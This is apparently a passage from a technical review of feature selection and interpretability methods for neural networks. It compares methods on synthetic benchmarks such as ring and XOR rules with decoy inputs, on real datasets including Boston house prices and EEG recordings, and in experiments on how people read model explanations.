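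The explanations are less complete than these results suggest. The rule about income covered only 76% of the data points that strongly activated the feature, and a rule for another feature covered 24%. Some features had no rule at all but still contributed to predictions. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge these gaps, and also that many features can be active at once. A typical prediction used about three features on a dataset of spam emails, 19 on credit data and 115 on the forest data, and few people could keep track of 115 rules, even short ones.

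Rules of this kind can lose information even without an autoencoder, as network A shows. A natural rule for its h1 is "x1 or x2 is on", and for its h2 it is "both are on". The corresponding rules for network B are "only x1 is on" and "only x2 is on", so the rules do show that the networks work differently. But the rule for network A's h1 treats it as either on or off, whereas its value is 2 when both inputs are on. Someone who reads "on" as 1 would calculate an output of 1 − 2 = −1 for those inputs, instead of 0.

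Another option is to predict with a simpler rule instead of trying to explain a complex network. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use a large pre-trained network to find training examples similar to each new case, then fit a linear correction to a shared linear model. The coefficients give each input's exact contribution to the class score. Over 386 classification tests, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the pre-trained network. The coefficients do not explain how the inputs led the network to choose those examples, or why the coefficients themselves have the values they do.

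## Tests on synthetic data where the relevant inputs are known

The small networks worked through so far have hand-chosen weights, so they show what can go wrong but not how often a method fails on a network that has learned from data. Nobody knows for certain which inputs matter in a real dataset, so researchers invent a rule, generate data from it, and check whether a method finds the inputs that appear in the rule.

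### How the tests work

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a rule that computes the output from a few inputs.
2. Generate random values for those inputs and use the rule to compute the output for each data point.
3. Add decoys, which are inputs with random values that play no part in the rule.
4. Train the network, let the method select or rank the inputs, and count how many of the relevant ones it finds.

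We can turn the staircase lamp example into such a test by adding 48 coin tosses as irrelevant inputs alongside the two switch positions. Irrelevant inputs need the same range and spread as the relevant ones, because otherwise a method could tell them apart without using the output.

Two numbers describe the result:

precision = relevant inputs selected / all inputs selected

recall = relevant inputs selected / all relevant inputs

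Either is easy to maximise alone. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* gives the example of a method that keeps all 500 inputs when only five are relevant, which has perfect recall and a precision of 0.01. The paper therefore reports the F1 score, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. For the same 500 inputs, some possible results are:

| Inputs selected | Relevant ones among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
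|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

Precision and recall are equal in the third row because the number of inputs selected matches the number of relevant ones. Many studies fix the number selected this way and report a single score.

### A dispute in ecology

Ecologists debated early on whether such tests are necessary. In 2003, *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, by Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, compared seven ways of measuring how much each input contributes to a network. They included the slopes of the output, a score computed from the weights, small disturbances of each input, Lek's profiles, and stepwise addition or removal of inputs. The data came from the field, so the comparison could show whether the methods agreed and how informative their results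 were, but not which ranking was right.

In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested the methods on simulated data in which they had set the relations themselves. The connection weights score, which adds up the signed products of the weights along each path, performed best.

A small example shows why the signs can matter. Take the network

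y = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2) − ReLU(2·x2)

with inputs that are never negative. The two terms in x2 cancel, so the output is simply x1. Connection weights give 1 for x1 and 2 − 2 = 0 for x2, which is correct. Garson's score ignores signs and gives x1 only 17% and x2 83%.

However, connection weights succeed here because neither ReLU ever switches off, which makes the network linear. In network B, they fail to identify the relevant inputs, while Garson's score succeeds. Which method does best in a simulation therefore depends on the simulated relations. Connection weights have an advantage when each input steadily raises or lowers the output, but not when an input's effect changes direction. Olden and colleagues' result is good evidence for relations like the ones they simulated, but it does not show that connection weights are the best choice for MLPs in general.

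Later work still used simulated data but proposed other ways to score the inputs. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, for example, randomises the inputs one at a time and measures how much each contributes to the network's predictive ability. The relations in its test data were also completely known. But results are hard to compare when each new method comes with its own simulated data.

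### Rings, XOR and decoys

A fairer comparison runs many methods on the same data and includes rules that are not simple. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, did this with about 20 methods. The figures below come from the revised version, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (2024). Each dataset has 1,000 points, half of them positive, and every input is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The four main rules are:

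- **RING** has two relevant inputs. A point is positive if it lies in a ring around the centre of the square, which means that |√((x1 − 0.5)² + (x2 − 0.5)²) − 0.35| ≤ 0.1151.
- **XOR** also has two. A point is positive if one input is above 0.5 and the other below.
- **RING+XOR** has four. A point is positive if the first pair lies in a ring or the second pair satisfies XOR.
- **RING+XOR+SUM** has six. A point is also positive if the sum of the last two inputs, plus some noise, is large enough.

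The researchers narrowed the rings and moved the cutoffs in the combined datasets to keep half the points positive. They started with no decoys and added them until there were 2,048 inputs in total, roughly doubling the number each time. They also shuffled the order of the inputs so that a method biased towards the first columns would gain no advantage.

For a dataset with k relevant inputs, the table shows the percentage of them that each method ranked in its top k. Each figure is an average over all the numbers of decoys. The second column is the average for random guessing, which follows from the sizes of the datasets.

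| Dataset | Guessing | Random forest | mRMR filter | LassoNet | Slopes of an ordinary MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RING | 18 | 100 | 100 | 35 | 32 |
| XOR | 18 | 55 | 11 | 82 | 58 |
| RING+XOR | 20 | 89 | 82 | 45 | 35 |
| RING+XOR+SUM | 25 | 85 | 75 | 64 | 54 |

The mRMR filter is the "maximum relevance, minimum redundancy" method described earlier. The MLP has two hidden layers of 16 units.

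These averages overstate how well the weaker methods perform. Every method scores 100% when a dataset has no decoys, and that case alone adds 9 percentage points to the average for RING or XOR. Those 9 points make up most of the mRMR filter's 11% average on XOR.

The averages also hide sudden failures. LassoNet's 82% average on XOR reflects nine perfect results out of eleven. It found both relevant inputs every time among up to 512 inputs, and the average implies that it found neither among 1,024 or 2,048. Most other methods lost accuracy sharply from 128 inputs onwards. On RING, every neural network's predictions were close to guesswork beyond 32 inputs, while the random forest still ranked the two relevant inputs first among 2,048. On RING+XOR with 256 inputs, only the random forest, its SHAP scores, the mRMR filter and LassoNet did clearly better than chance.

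The decline was more gradual on RING+XOR+SUM, probably because it has several kinds of relevant input. The networks tended to find the XOR inputs, the forest and the mRMR filter found the ring inputs, and most methods found the two that are added together. Passemiers and colleagues suggest that additive inputs can hide the others in real data too, unless there are many data points.

### Why random forests did better

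A random forest averages many decision trees, here 500. Each tree splits the data on one input at a time, at the cutoff that best separates the classes. This works on RING because each relevant input provides some information on its own. By the formula above, 71% of the points with x1 = 0.2 are positive, compared with 46% of those with x1 = 0.5 and none of those within 0.03 of either edge. A first split on x1 therefore improves the separation, and the next split can build on it. This also explains the mRMR filter's perfect score. Simple mutual information did well on RING too, averaging 93%.

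On XOR, half the points are positive whatever the value of x1, so a first cut on x1 looks no better than a cut on a decoy. A tree that happened to make the right first cut could then succeed, but with hundreds of decoys this rarely happens. The forest scored 55%, slightly below the score from the slopes of an ordinary MLP, although very few cuts would separate the classes.

The forest's better average partly reflects the choice of datasets. Three of the four contain ring inputs, which a method can detect one at a time. A benchmark of XOR problems would favour LassoNet. Passemiers and colleagues argue that inputs with some individual relation to the output are more common in practice, which would make the forest's advantage relevant to real data. This seems plausible, but the synthetic data cannot confirm it.

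Relief, a simpler predecessor of the ReliefF filter, scored 73% on XOR, second only to LassoNet. Such methods compare nearby data points, and decoys weaken them by adding to the distances between points. With 256 inputs, distances between points of the same class had almost the same distribution as distances between points of different classes.

### Whether the network or the ranking is at fault

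A low score for an MLP's slopes could mean either that the network learned the rule but the slopes misrepresented it, or that the network learned something else and the slopes represented that correctly.

The network was probably the main problem in this benchmark. Passemiers and colleagues applied ten importance scores, including slopes, permutation importance and an approximation of SHAP, to MLPs of the same design. All ten averaged between 30% and 34% on RING and between 55% and 58% on XOR. Methods this different would be unlikely to fail to the same extent if the networks had learned the rule. The networks' poor predictions on RING also suggest that they had not learned it.

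Another experiment showed that the networks were fitting the decoys instead. The researchers trained an MLP on 1,000 points whose inputs were all decoys, without the usual early stopping. With 64 inputs, it fit the points almost perfectly, although there was nothing to learn. This is less surprising because an MLP of this size has 1,329 weights and biases, more than the number of data points. An accurate importance score for such a network would give high values to decoys, because the network relies on them. LassoNet did not fit the decoys even with 2,048 inputs, probably because it uses held-out data to decide how many inputs to keep.

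More careful tuning did not solve the problem. An automatic search over the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings ran for up to 12 hours per dataset, on versions with 128 and 2,048 inputs, but the best networks still predicted poorly, with scores such as 0.576 on XOR, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Training failed to find a network that solves XOR among 2,048 inputs, although one exists, because a small network that solves XOR without decoys would still solve it if each added input had a weight of zero.

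However, the results depend on the settings. The 2023 version used a penalty on squared weights 1,000 times stronger than the revised version's, and the two differed in some other ways. DeepPINK, a neural method that compares each input with an artificial knockoff, averaged 17% on XOR in the 2023 version and 34% in the revised one. Passemiers and colleagues describe feature selection as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a good ranking requires a good model, which is hard to train before removing the irrelevant inputs.

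A network can have a low prediction error without having learned the right relations. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks*, a hydrology study, used synthetic data and found that the relations extracted from a network were a better guide to its correctness than its prediction error. Checking the extracted relations is straightforward when the true relations are known, but an analyst with real data has nothing to compare them with.

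### Stochastic gates on noisy XOR

Stochastic gates were not part of this benchmark, but the paper that introduced them includes its own XOR test. Its inputs are 0 or 1, as in network A, and the first two determine the output. The researchers generated 1,500 points and used 70% for testing, 405 for training and the rest for validation. They varied the number of decoys and repeated each experiment 20 times.

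A perfect ranking puts the two relevant inputs first and second, so their median rank is 1.5. Only the gates and the three tree-based methods achieved this. The Lasso did not, nor did a linear classifier or two neural methods with penalties on the weights. The gates with normally distributed noise also gave the most stable rankings. This stability may not carry over to real data, since *A weight-sharing Bayesian neural network for consistent feature selection* found them the least consistent of three methods over ten runs on four real datasets.

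The trees' success looks inconsistent with the random forest's 55% in the other benchmark. This may be partly because binary inputs are easier for a tree. A binary input has only one possible cut, and after a cut on x1, a cut on x2 separates the classes completely. With continuous inputs, the tree also has to find cutoffs close to 0.5. The number of decoys may also have differed.

The comparison with the other neural methods is less conclusive because it compares complete procedures and does not isolate the effect of the gates. The network with gates had hidden layers of 476, 490 and 14 units and was trained for 20,000 passes through the data. One of the other methods used layers of 100 and 10 units, and another used layers of 100, 10 and 5 units and only 800 passes. The researchers tried tuning these methods automatically but kept the settings from the original papers because those worked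 better.

In a further test, five inputs determined the class, 15 were random mixtures of those five with added noise, and 480 were decoys. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, the gates selected only relevant inputs, and often exactly five. The meaning of precision is less clear here because a mixture helps to predict the output but is not part of the rule, so whoever computes precision has to decide whether selecting a mixture is a mistake.

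### The feature selection layer

Suwa and colleagues tested both the original feature selection layer and their post-hoc version. Their first synthetic dataset was XOR with 500 points and 50 binary inputs. Every method, including integrated gradients and the other comparison scores, ranked the two relevant inputs first in every run. This is compatible with the results of Passemiers and colleagues, who saw the sharp decline on XOR only with more inputs.

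The second dataset, SynthA, had 3,000 points and 100 inputs, 30 of them relevant. The points formed clusters around the corners of a 30-dimensional cube, and each class had half of the clusters. The table gives the share of the top 30 inputs that were relevant (guessing would give 0.3) and two measures of stability. The Jaccard index is the number of inputs that two top-30 lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. The Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves.

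| Method | Relevant inputs in top 30 | Jaccard index | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Post-hoc layer | 0.906 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Five other scores | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.86 to 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.98 |

The post-hoc layer found about 27 of the 30 relevant inputs, and two of its lists typically had about 26 inputs in common. Here the ranking method probably caused the misses, because the other scores found 29 or 30 relevant inputs in the same trained networks, so the networks must have been using those inputs. Suwa and colleagues suspect that the structure of the dataset hindered the layer, but they do not identify a mechanism. The layer did improve the network's predictions on SynthA, so better predictions are not a sign of a more accurate ranking.

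All of these stability figures come from runs on slightly different training data. The researchers divided the data into 11 parts and left out a different part in each run, so any two runs shared 90% of their training points. Entirely new samples would probably give lower figures.

They also computed Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all the inputs. On SynthA it was between 0.75 and 0.81 for every method, and on XOR it was close to zero, even though the top two inputs never changed. The 48 irrelevant inputs make up nearly the whole ranking, and their order is random. A low rank correlation is therefore not a concern if the top inputs stay the same.

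Suwa and colleagues then checked the rankings by setting the highest-ranked inputs to zero and measuring how much worse the original network performed. Its accuracy fell substantially once they had zeroed the top two inputs for XOR or the top 30 for SynthA, and it fell by a similar amount for every method. Analysts can run this check on real data because it does not require knowing which inputs are relevant, but on SynthA it did not reveal that one list contained fewer relevant inputs than the others.

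### How far an invented rule resembles real data

A method that succeeds on SynthA may still fail on gene measurements, which may have thousands of inputs and fewer than a hundred samples. SynthA has 30 data points for every input, while the largest datasets in the benchmark by Passemiers and colleagues have about one for every two inputs. When the researchers reduced the number of points to 500 and 250, the tree-based methods, the mRMR filter and LassoNet still outperformed the others.

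The inputs in most of these tests are also independent of one another, which is rare in real data. Passemiers and colleagues therefore built a fifth dataset in which some inputs cause the outcome and others are related to it only through a common cause. It has seven causes, or 81 relevant inputs counting the indirectly related ones. SHAP scores from the random forest did best, but on average they placed only two of the seven causes in the top seven. Nearly all the MLP-based scores placed one there. No method was clearly better than the others at separating causes from the rest, as expected from the earlier argument about causes.

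*A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on "toy synthetic datasets", and judges each selection method by how well networks perform with the inputs it selects. This avoids the need for an invented rule, but the relevant inputs are no longer known, and accuracy may not identify them because different sets of inputs can lead to the same accuracy.

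Researchers can also use more realistic inputs while still knowing the right answer. In one of the two simulation studies in *Nonparametric IPSS*, the inputs are real measurements of gene activity, and only the output is made up, using a nonlinear function of a few of them. This tests a method on the correlations between real genes, and researchers can still count its mistakes. The function is still a guess about how genes might affect an outcome, so the researchers randomised it heavily instead of relying on a single rule.

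## Tests and case studies on real data

Real outcomes have no known rule to check a selection of features against, so researchers usually judge the selection by how well a network predicts with those features.

### The retraining test

The usual test goes as follows:

1. Set some of the data aside for testing.
2. Rank the inputs using only the remaining data, and keep the top k.
3. Train a new network on those k inputs.
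4. Measure its error on the test data.
5. Do the same for other selection methods with the same k, repeat everything on several splits of the data, and compare the average errors.

A good comparison also includes k inputs picked at random. If many inputs carry similar information, a random pick can predict well too, so a low error is only weak evidence for the method.

The test measures whether the selected inputs are enough for a new network trained on them, not which inputs the first network used. For example, if x4 is a copy of x1, a selection with x4 in place of x1 passes the test even if the first network ignores x4.

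### TRUST on eight regression datasets

Liapis and colleagues used this test on TRUST, their method for disconnecting inputs from a trained network. They used eight datasets, networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 10 units, and 15 random 80/20 splits into training and test data. Every method removed one input at a time, retraining the network after each removal, until one was left. The four comparison methods chose inputs at random, by the sum of their absolute weights, by Pearson correlation with the output, or by SHAP score.

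TRUST had the best overall score at all three depths, and random selection had the worst. TRUST's lead was clearest with one hidden layer. The ranking of the other three methods kept changing as the number of inputs fell, and Liapis and colleagues found it hard to say which of them was best.

The overall score gives five points to the best method on a dataset and one to the worst, so it does not show how large the lead was. Three of the eight datasets also describe the same buildings, with the heating load, the cooling load or both as the output, so a method that suits these buildings gets credit three times. The test data may also not have been fully separate. According to the main text, the representative points for TRUST's program came from the whole dataset, but according to an appendix, they came from the training set. If the main text is right, TRUST used some of the test data to choose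 its inputs.

The order in which TRUST dropped the inputs was fairly consistent across the three depths:

| Dataset | Kept longest | Dropped earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete slump | Water content | Superplasticiser content |
| Yacht resistance | Froude number (speed relative to length) | Hull shape or centre of buoyancy |
| Boston house prices | Share of "lower status" residents | Large-lot zoning, position on the river |
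| Building energy (three datasets) | Overall height | Orientation, distribution of glazing |
| Reports of potholes, graffiti and the like | Days online, source, trash as the issue, one city | None named |
| Aerofoil noise | Frequency, a boundary-layer thickness | Speed of the airflow |

Some of these results agree with what engineers would expect. For example, a yacht's resistance rises steeply with its speed. Others are easy to misread. Airflow speed was removed early because, in these data, the networks lost the least accuracy without it. It still affects noise, since faster air is generally louder. A building's height, roof area, surface area and compactness all describe its shape, so height may have lasted longest partly because it can stand in for the others.

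### Adding surplus inputs to real data

Another way to test a method is to add inputs to a real dataset and see whether the method selects the original ones. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) did this with 12 datasets and three kinds of added input. Random inputs were pure noise, corrupted inputs were copies of original inputs with noise added, and second-order inputs were products of two original inputs. Each method selected as many inputs as the dataset originally had, and the researchers then trained networks on those inputs from 10 random starts.

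The table shows the average rank (1 is best) of each of the nine methods when three quarters of the inputs had been added and the final network was an MLP.

| Selection method | Random | Corrupted | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 7.4 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Test of each input alone | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| LassoNet | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Random forest | 2.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
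| Deep Lasso | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Removing noise helped the MLPs a great deal on some datasets. Accuracy in recognising hand gestures rose from 41.7% with all the inputs to 61.0% with those chosen by a random forest. On most other datasets, the gain was a few percentage points. Noise also harmed MLPs more, on average, than it harmed boosted trees or a transformer, a more elaborate kind of network.

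The filter that tests each input alone measures its linear relation to a numerical output, or the difference in its averages between classes. It was among the best methods when the added inputs were pure noise, but no better than keeping every input when they were corrupted copies. This is probably because a noisy copy of a strong input is still more strongly related to the output than a weak original is, so the filter fills its quota with copies and leaves out inputs that would have added new information.

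Second-order inputs are harder to judge, because selecting one need not be a mistake. In network A, the product x1·x2 is useful, since y = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. The product also correlates with y, while x1 and x2 do not, so a correlation filter would choose only the product. The lowest possible mean squared error is 0.167 with the product alone and 0 with all three inputs. Real data can produce much larger drops in performance. In predicting forest type from maps, an MLP trained on the filter's selection reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for one trained on all the inputs. Similarly, on a dataset of photographed objects, accuracy was 45.9% with the inputs selected by XGBoost and 95.2% with all of them.

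Deep Lasso did best on the two harder kinds of addition. It trains the network to minimise

α · error + (1 − α) · Σj √( Σi (∂error/∂xij)² )

where xij is the value of input j at data point i, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The second part is large if small changes to an input would change the error, so training makes the network insensitive to inputs it can do without. What remains of this sensitivity after training is the input's score. For linear models the penalty amounts to the ordinary Lasso. The researchers who built the benchmark also invented Deep Lasso, though, so its lead needs confirmation from somebody else.

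The methods ranked the inputs most similarly when the added inputs were noise, and least similarly when they were second-order. This fits the paper's view that telling noise from information is the easy part of the problem. Real datasets rarely contain pure noise inputs, but they often contain near-copies and inputs calculated from other inputs.

### SelectArena

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, and it leaves most of its data as originally recorded. It started from 368 candidate datasets and kept 71 that were real, suited to prediction and had at least 10 inputs. Only one of the 12 datasets in the 2023 benchmark meets these criteria. The study ran 15 methods, including random selection, at five subset sizes. These sizes are 4, 7, 10, 14 and 17 for a dataset with 20 inputs, and 3, 6, 14, 34 and 80 for one with 192. Each selection was used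 to train five kinds of model, one of them an MLP with carefully chosen default settings. With three repetitions, that came to 79,875 runs.

To combine results from different datasets, Schäfer and colleagues calculated how far each method reduced the error of random selection:

improvement = 100 · (error with random inputs − error with selected inputs) / error with random inputs

The four best methods on this measure were importance scores from a random forest, importance scores from a single decision tree, mutual information, and the F-test, the single-input test used in the 2023 benchmark. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. For one of the models, the best and worst methods were 15.8 percentage points apart, whereas changing the model while keeping the method fixed never changed the result by more than 5.4 points. Matching the method to the model did not help much.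 For example, tree-based scores worked best with a pre-trained network rather than with tree-based models.

Mutual information and the F-test score inputs one at a time, and both would fail on network A. Their average success across 71 datasets supports the suggestion by Passemiers and colleagues that inputs with some individual relation to the output are common in practice. However, the average can hide important interactions in particular datasets.

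Schäfer and colleagues also ran two tests on the selected inputs themselves. To test stability, they drew 25 random resamples of each dataset and compared the selections, using a measure that is about 0 for random selections and 1 for identical ones. Most methods were stable when there were many data points per input and much less stable when there were few. To test what they call validity, they added noise inputs and counted how many of the selected inputs were originals. The F-test did very well on both tests, and they recommend it when the aim is interpretability.

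That recommendation needs some care. The F-test gives near-copies nearly the same score, so it tends to keep or drop them all, and its list may be repetitive as well as stable. The validity test also added only pure noise, the one kind of added input that the same filter handled well in 2023. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that independent noise is simpler than what methods face in practice. In their results, a method designed to discard redundant inputs kept more noise than random selection did, possibly because noise, unlike many real inputs, duplicates nothing. For a dataset full of calculated or overlapping quantities, the 2023 results are probably the better guide.

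SelectArena is also a poor test of wrappers. Forward selection and backward elimination were slow, unstable and inaccurate, but each method had only one hour per run, after which the software filled any missing selections with random inputs. This happened in up to 47% of backward elimination runs. The wrappers also tested their subsets on boosted trees, so the result is weak evidence about the retrained MLPs that Romero and Sopena recommended. The 15 methods did not include stochastic gates, LassoNet, TRUST or Deep Lasso. The benchmark therefore shows that an MLP can do well with inputs that simple methods chose, but it does not show whether methods built for MLPs would do better.

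### How much the chosen inputs change

Accuracy can stay the same while the list of important inputs changes. Suwa and colleagues measured this on 5,172 emails, using the frequencies of 3,000 words to predict whether an email was spam. They used the same methods and the same kind of overlapping training sets as on the synthetic data. The Jaccard index for the 100 top-ranked words ranged from 0.382 to 0.486 across the seven methods.

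An index of 0.382 means that two lists of 100 words have about 55 in common, and 0.486 means about 65. Two random lists would share about three, so the scores are clearly not random. But 35 to 45 of the 100 words changed between runs, even though the training emails were mostly the same. The predictions were only slightly worse with either layer. The F1 score was 0.976 for the ordinary network, 0.973 with the post-hoc layer and 0.968 with the original layer.

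The words probably carry so much of the same information that many different lists work. Consistent with this, Suwa and colleagues reported a significant loss of accuracy after setting the 2,000 top-ranked words of the 3,000 to zero without retraining. A list of 100 words shows only a small part of what such a network can use.

The lists varied more between methods on the liver data, which have 22,284 gene measurements for each sample. Two lists of 100 genes had about 22 to 64 genes in common, depending on the method. The post-hoc layer was the most stable of the seven methods on these data but the least stable on the synthetic dataset SynthA, so a method's stability on one dataset evidently does not reliably predict its stability on another. An analyst can repeat the ranking on resampled data and report how often each input reaches the top, instead of publishing the list from a single run.

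### Selecting inputs by eye

Benchmarks average over many datasets and usually leave out the plots. A case study examines one problem in detail, so it can show how selection and visualisation work together and let a specialist compare the result with what is already known. A single case can prove that an approach can work or that it does not always work, but it cannot show how often the approach succeeds, especially if researchers are more likely to publish successes.

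Wang's master's thesis, *A Hybrid Intelligent System for Data Analysis and Visualization* (2007), selects features by visual inspection. The method divides a circle into segments, one for each input and output, and shows every data value as a coloured pixel. A person looks for inputs whose colours change along with the output's and discards the rest before training an MLP. Wang tested the method on two standard classification problems, irises and wines, and on the diagnosis of acute stroke. The resulting networks were at least as accurate as MLPs trained on all the inputs or on inputs from principal component analysis.

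This shows that a person can find a sufficient set of inputs by eye in a few problems. However, the picture is a filter that takes one input at a time, so it would miss x1 and x2 in network A, as other such filters do. Wang notes that this kind of interpretation is rather subjective, so another person might keep different inputs.

### House prices in Boston

In the peer-reviewed study *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, Oh (2025) trained an MLP on the Boston house prices that Liapis and colleagues also used. The network's typical error was about $2,330. Permutation importance ranked the share of "lower status" residents first, followed by the distance to employment centres and the number of rooms. Shuffling the first feature more than doubled the error. The lowest-ranked features were whether the area bordered the Charles River, the share of industrial land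 and large-lot zoning.

TRUST also ranked the share of "lower status" residents first, with the river and large-lot zoning at the bottom. The two studies used different networks and different kinds of score, so their agreement makes it less likely that these results are due to one method. Both used the same data, so their agreement is not evidence that the results hold for houses elsewhere.

Selecting inputs by the correlations Oh reports would have given a different result. Distance to employment has the second-weakest correlation with price among the 13 inputs, at 0.25, but ranked second in the network. The share of industrial land has the fourth-strongest, at −0.48, but ranked near the bottom. Perhaps the effect of distance is curved or depends on other inputs, and the industrial share repeats information in other inputs. But shuffling can also exaggerate the importance of correlated inputs,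 as Hooker and Mentch found, so the ranking alone does not show why it disagrees with the correlations. Plotting ICE lines for distance would be a sensible next step.

Oh's own method explains one prediction at a time. It divides the value of each hidden unit among the inputs in proportion to their weighted contributions, and passes these shares through the layers until they add up to the output. For one house with a predicted price of $29,060, the number of rooms contributed $71,670, the pupil-teacher ratio −$24,980, and the 7.53% share of "lower status" residents −$8,560.

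For the same house and network, SHAP gave this share a score of +$2,140. Both scores can be right because the methods use different baselines. SHAP compares the house with the average prediction, and 7.53% is a low share for these data, which raises the predicted price. Oh's method compares the share with an input of zero, so any share lowers the predicted price. Someone who sees only one of the two charts could easily misjudge whether this input raises or lowers the predicted price.

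The second-largest positive contribution, $20,610, came from an input that the dataset's creators calculated from the proportion of Black residents. Its value for this house corresponds to a proportion of zero. The $20,610 is a product of one network's arithmetic, and it would be a serious mistake to read it as the effect of a neighbourhood's racial make-up on the value of a house. The network cannot separate such an effect from everything else that differed between these neighbourhoods.

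Oh also provides a plot with a slider for each input, which recalculates the price and all the contributions as the user moves a slider. Moving one slider traces the ICE line for that house, so the user can see the direction of the effect, which is unclear from the two bar charts.

### Predicting alcoholism from brain recordings

*Assessing evolutionary algorithms and input analysis techniques for explaining EEG alcoholism readings*, a student conference paper by Hill, applied both strategies to a harder problem. It used recordings from 122 people, 77 of them alcoholic, each with 64 electrodes on the scalp. Each one-second trial had 192 inputs, which were the average signals at each electrode in three frequency bands. There were 11,057 trials, and Hill kept all of each person's trials in the same part of the data so that the network could not succeed by recognising people it had already seen.

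The best network had one hidden layer and classified 61.11% of the test trials correctly. Always answering "alcoholic" could do about as well, because 63% of the people in the study were alcoholic, although the test set was somewhat more balanced, so the exact figure for it may be lower. A fairer measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which was 0.53 for this network, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random trial from an alcoholic than to a random trial from a non-alcoholic.

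Hill then ranked the inputs in three ways. The first ranking came from the weights, by a formula equivalent to Garson's, and the second from average LIME scores. The third, called Arctan, measured how much each input differed from the other inputs, without using the network or the outcome at all. The three top tens had no input in common. For the retraining test, Hill trained 10 new networks on the highest-ranked inputs and, as a control, 10 more on the lowest-ranked:

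| Ranking | Inputs kept | Accuracy with the highest-ranked (%) | Accuracy with the lowest-ranked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16 | 62.27 | 61.96 |
| Weights | 64 | 62.36 | 61.16 |
| LIME | 16 | 62.34 | 61.20 |
| LIME | 64 | 61.41 | 62.35 |
| Arctan | 16 | 61.87 | 62.12 |
| Arctan | 64 | 62.27 | 61.29 |

In the first row, the 16 inputs that the weights ranked highest gave higher accuracy than all 192. This is weak evidence for the ranking, because the control, the 16 lowest-ranked inputs, did almost as well. The difference of 0.31 percentage points is about five of the 1,677 test trials. The largest difference in the table, 1.2 points, is about 20 trials, while the 18 people in the test set supplied an average of 93 each. In two of the six comparisons, the lowest-ranked inputs did better than the highest-ranked.

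Hill's explanation is that many different sets of inputs can support similar predictions, which is plausible for electrodes that sit close together. Equal results would also appear if none of the networks had learned much, and the AUC values make this more likely. All the networks with selected inputs had a lower AUC than the full network's 0.53, even though most had higher accuracy. The recordings may still contain useful information, since Hill cites networks that reached accuracies between 60.5% and 75.6% using the complete signals instead of averages.

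The last step was to draw the scores on a flattened map of the scalp, with red, green and blue for the three frequency bands. This is a good way to present 192 scores because each one appears at the position of its electrode. The LIME map showed a few distinct spots, mostly in a single colour, while the map of the weight-based scores had mixed tones. Hill called the LIME map particularly effective and suggested that its few distinct inputs might help explain a causal mechanism.

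The map cannot support that hope, because Hill rescaled each set of scores to run from 0 to 1 before colouring it. The largest score is therefore always bright, however little the network has learned. Even a network with an AUC of 0.53 has weights and LIME scores that can form a clear pattern. In this case the pattern describes how a network arrives at answers that are barely better than chance, so it is of little use for understanding alcoholism.

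As a control, Hill could have tested the map by shuffling the labels "alcoholic" and "not alcoholic" among the people, training the network again and drawing a new map, repeating this perhaps 20 times. If the maps from shuffled labels had equally distinct spots, the spots in the original map would not be evidence of a difference between the two groups.

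## Experiments with people

Hill's scalp maps looked informative although the network behind them performed barely better than chance. How readers interpret such a picture can't be calculated from the network, so it has to be tested on people. In the largest set of experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people predict apartment prices with a model's help. They pre-registered all four experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

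### Two inputs or eight, visible or hidden

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online, who estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, its maintenance fee and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About a fifth of them had no model to help them. The others had a linear regression that used either two of the eight inputs or all of them, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The two-input model was

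price = $350,000 · bathrooms + $1,000 · square feet − $260,000

The eight-input model kept these three numbers and added terms for the other six inputs. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. Their predictions were the same to the nearest $100,000 for all but one of the test apartments, and people saw only the rounded figures. Any difference in behaviour between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

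After ten practice apartments, each person saw twelve new ones. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused the first group.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. The table shows how the average size of people's errors changed with the presentation. The figures, calculated from the published test statistics, are in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread among people in the same group. Negative numbers mean smaller errors.

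| Change in presentation | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight inputs to two, coefficients visible | −1.10 | −1.25 |
| Eight inputs to two, coefficients hidden | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Hidden to visible coefficients, two inputs | −0.63 | −0.76 |
| Hidden to visible coefficients, eight inputs | +0.18 | +0.31 |

Reducing the number of inputs made people much better at predicting the model's output when they could see its coefficients, but only slightly better when they couldn't. With eight inputs, people predicted the output slightly less accurately when they could see the coefficients than when they couldn't.
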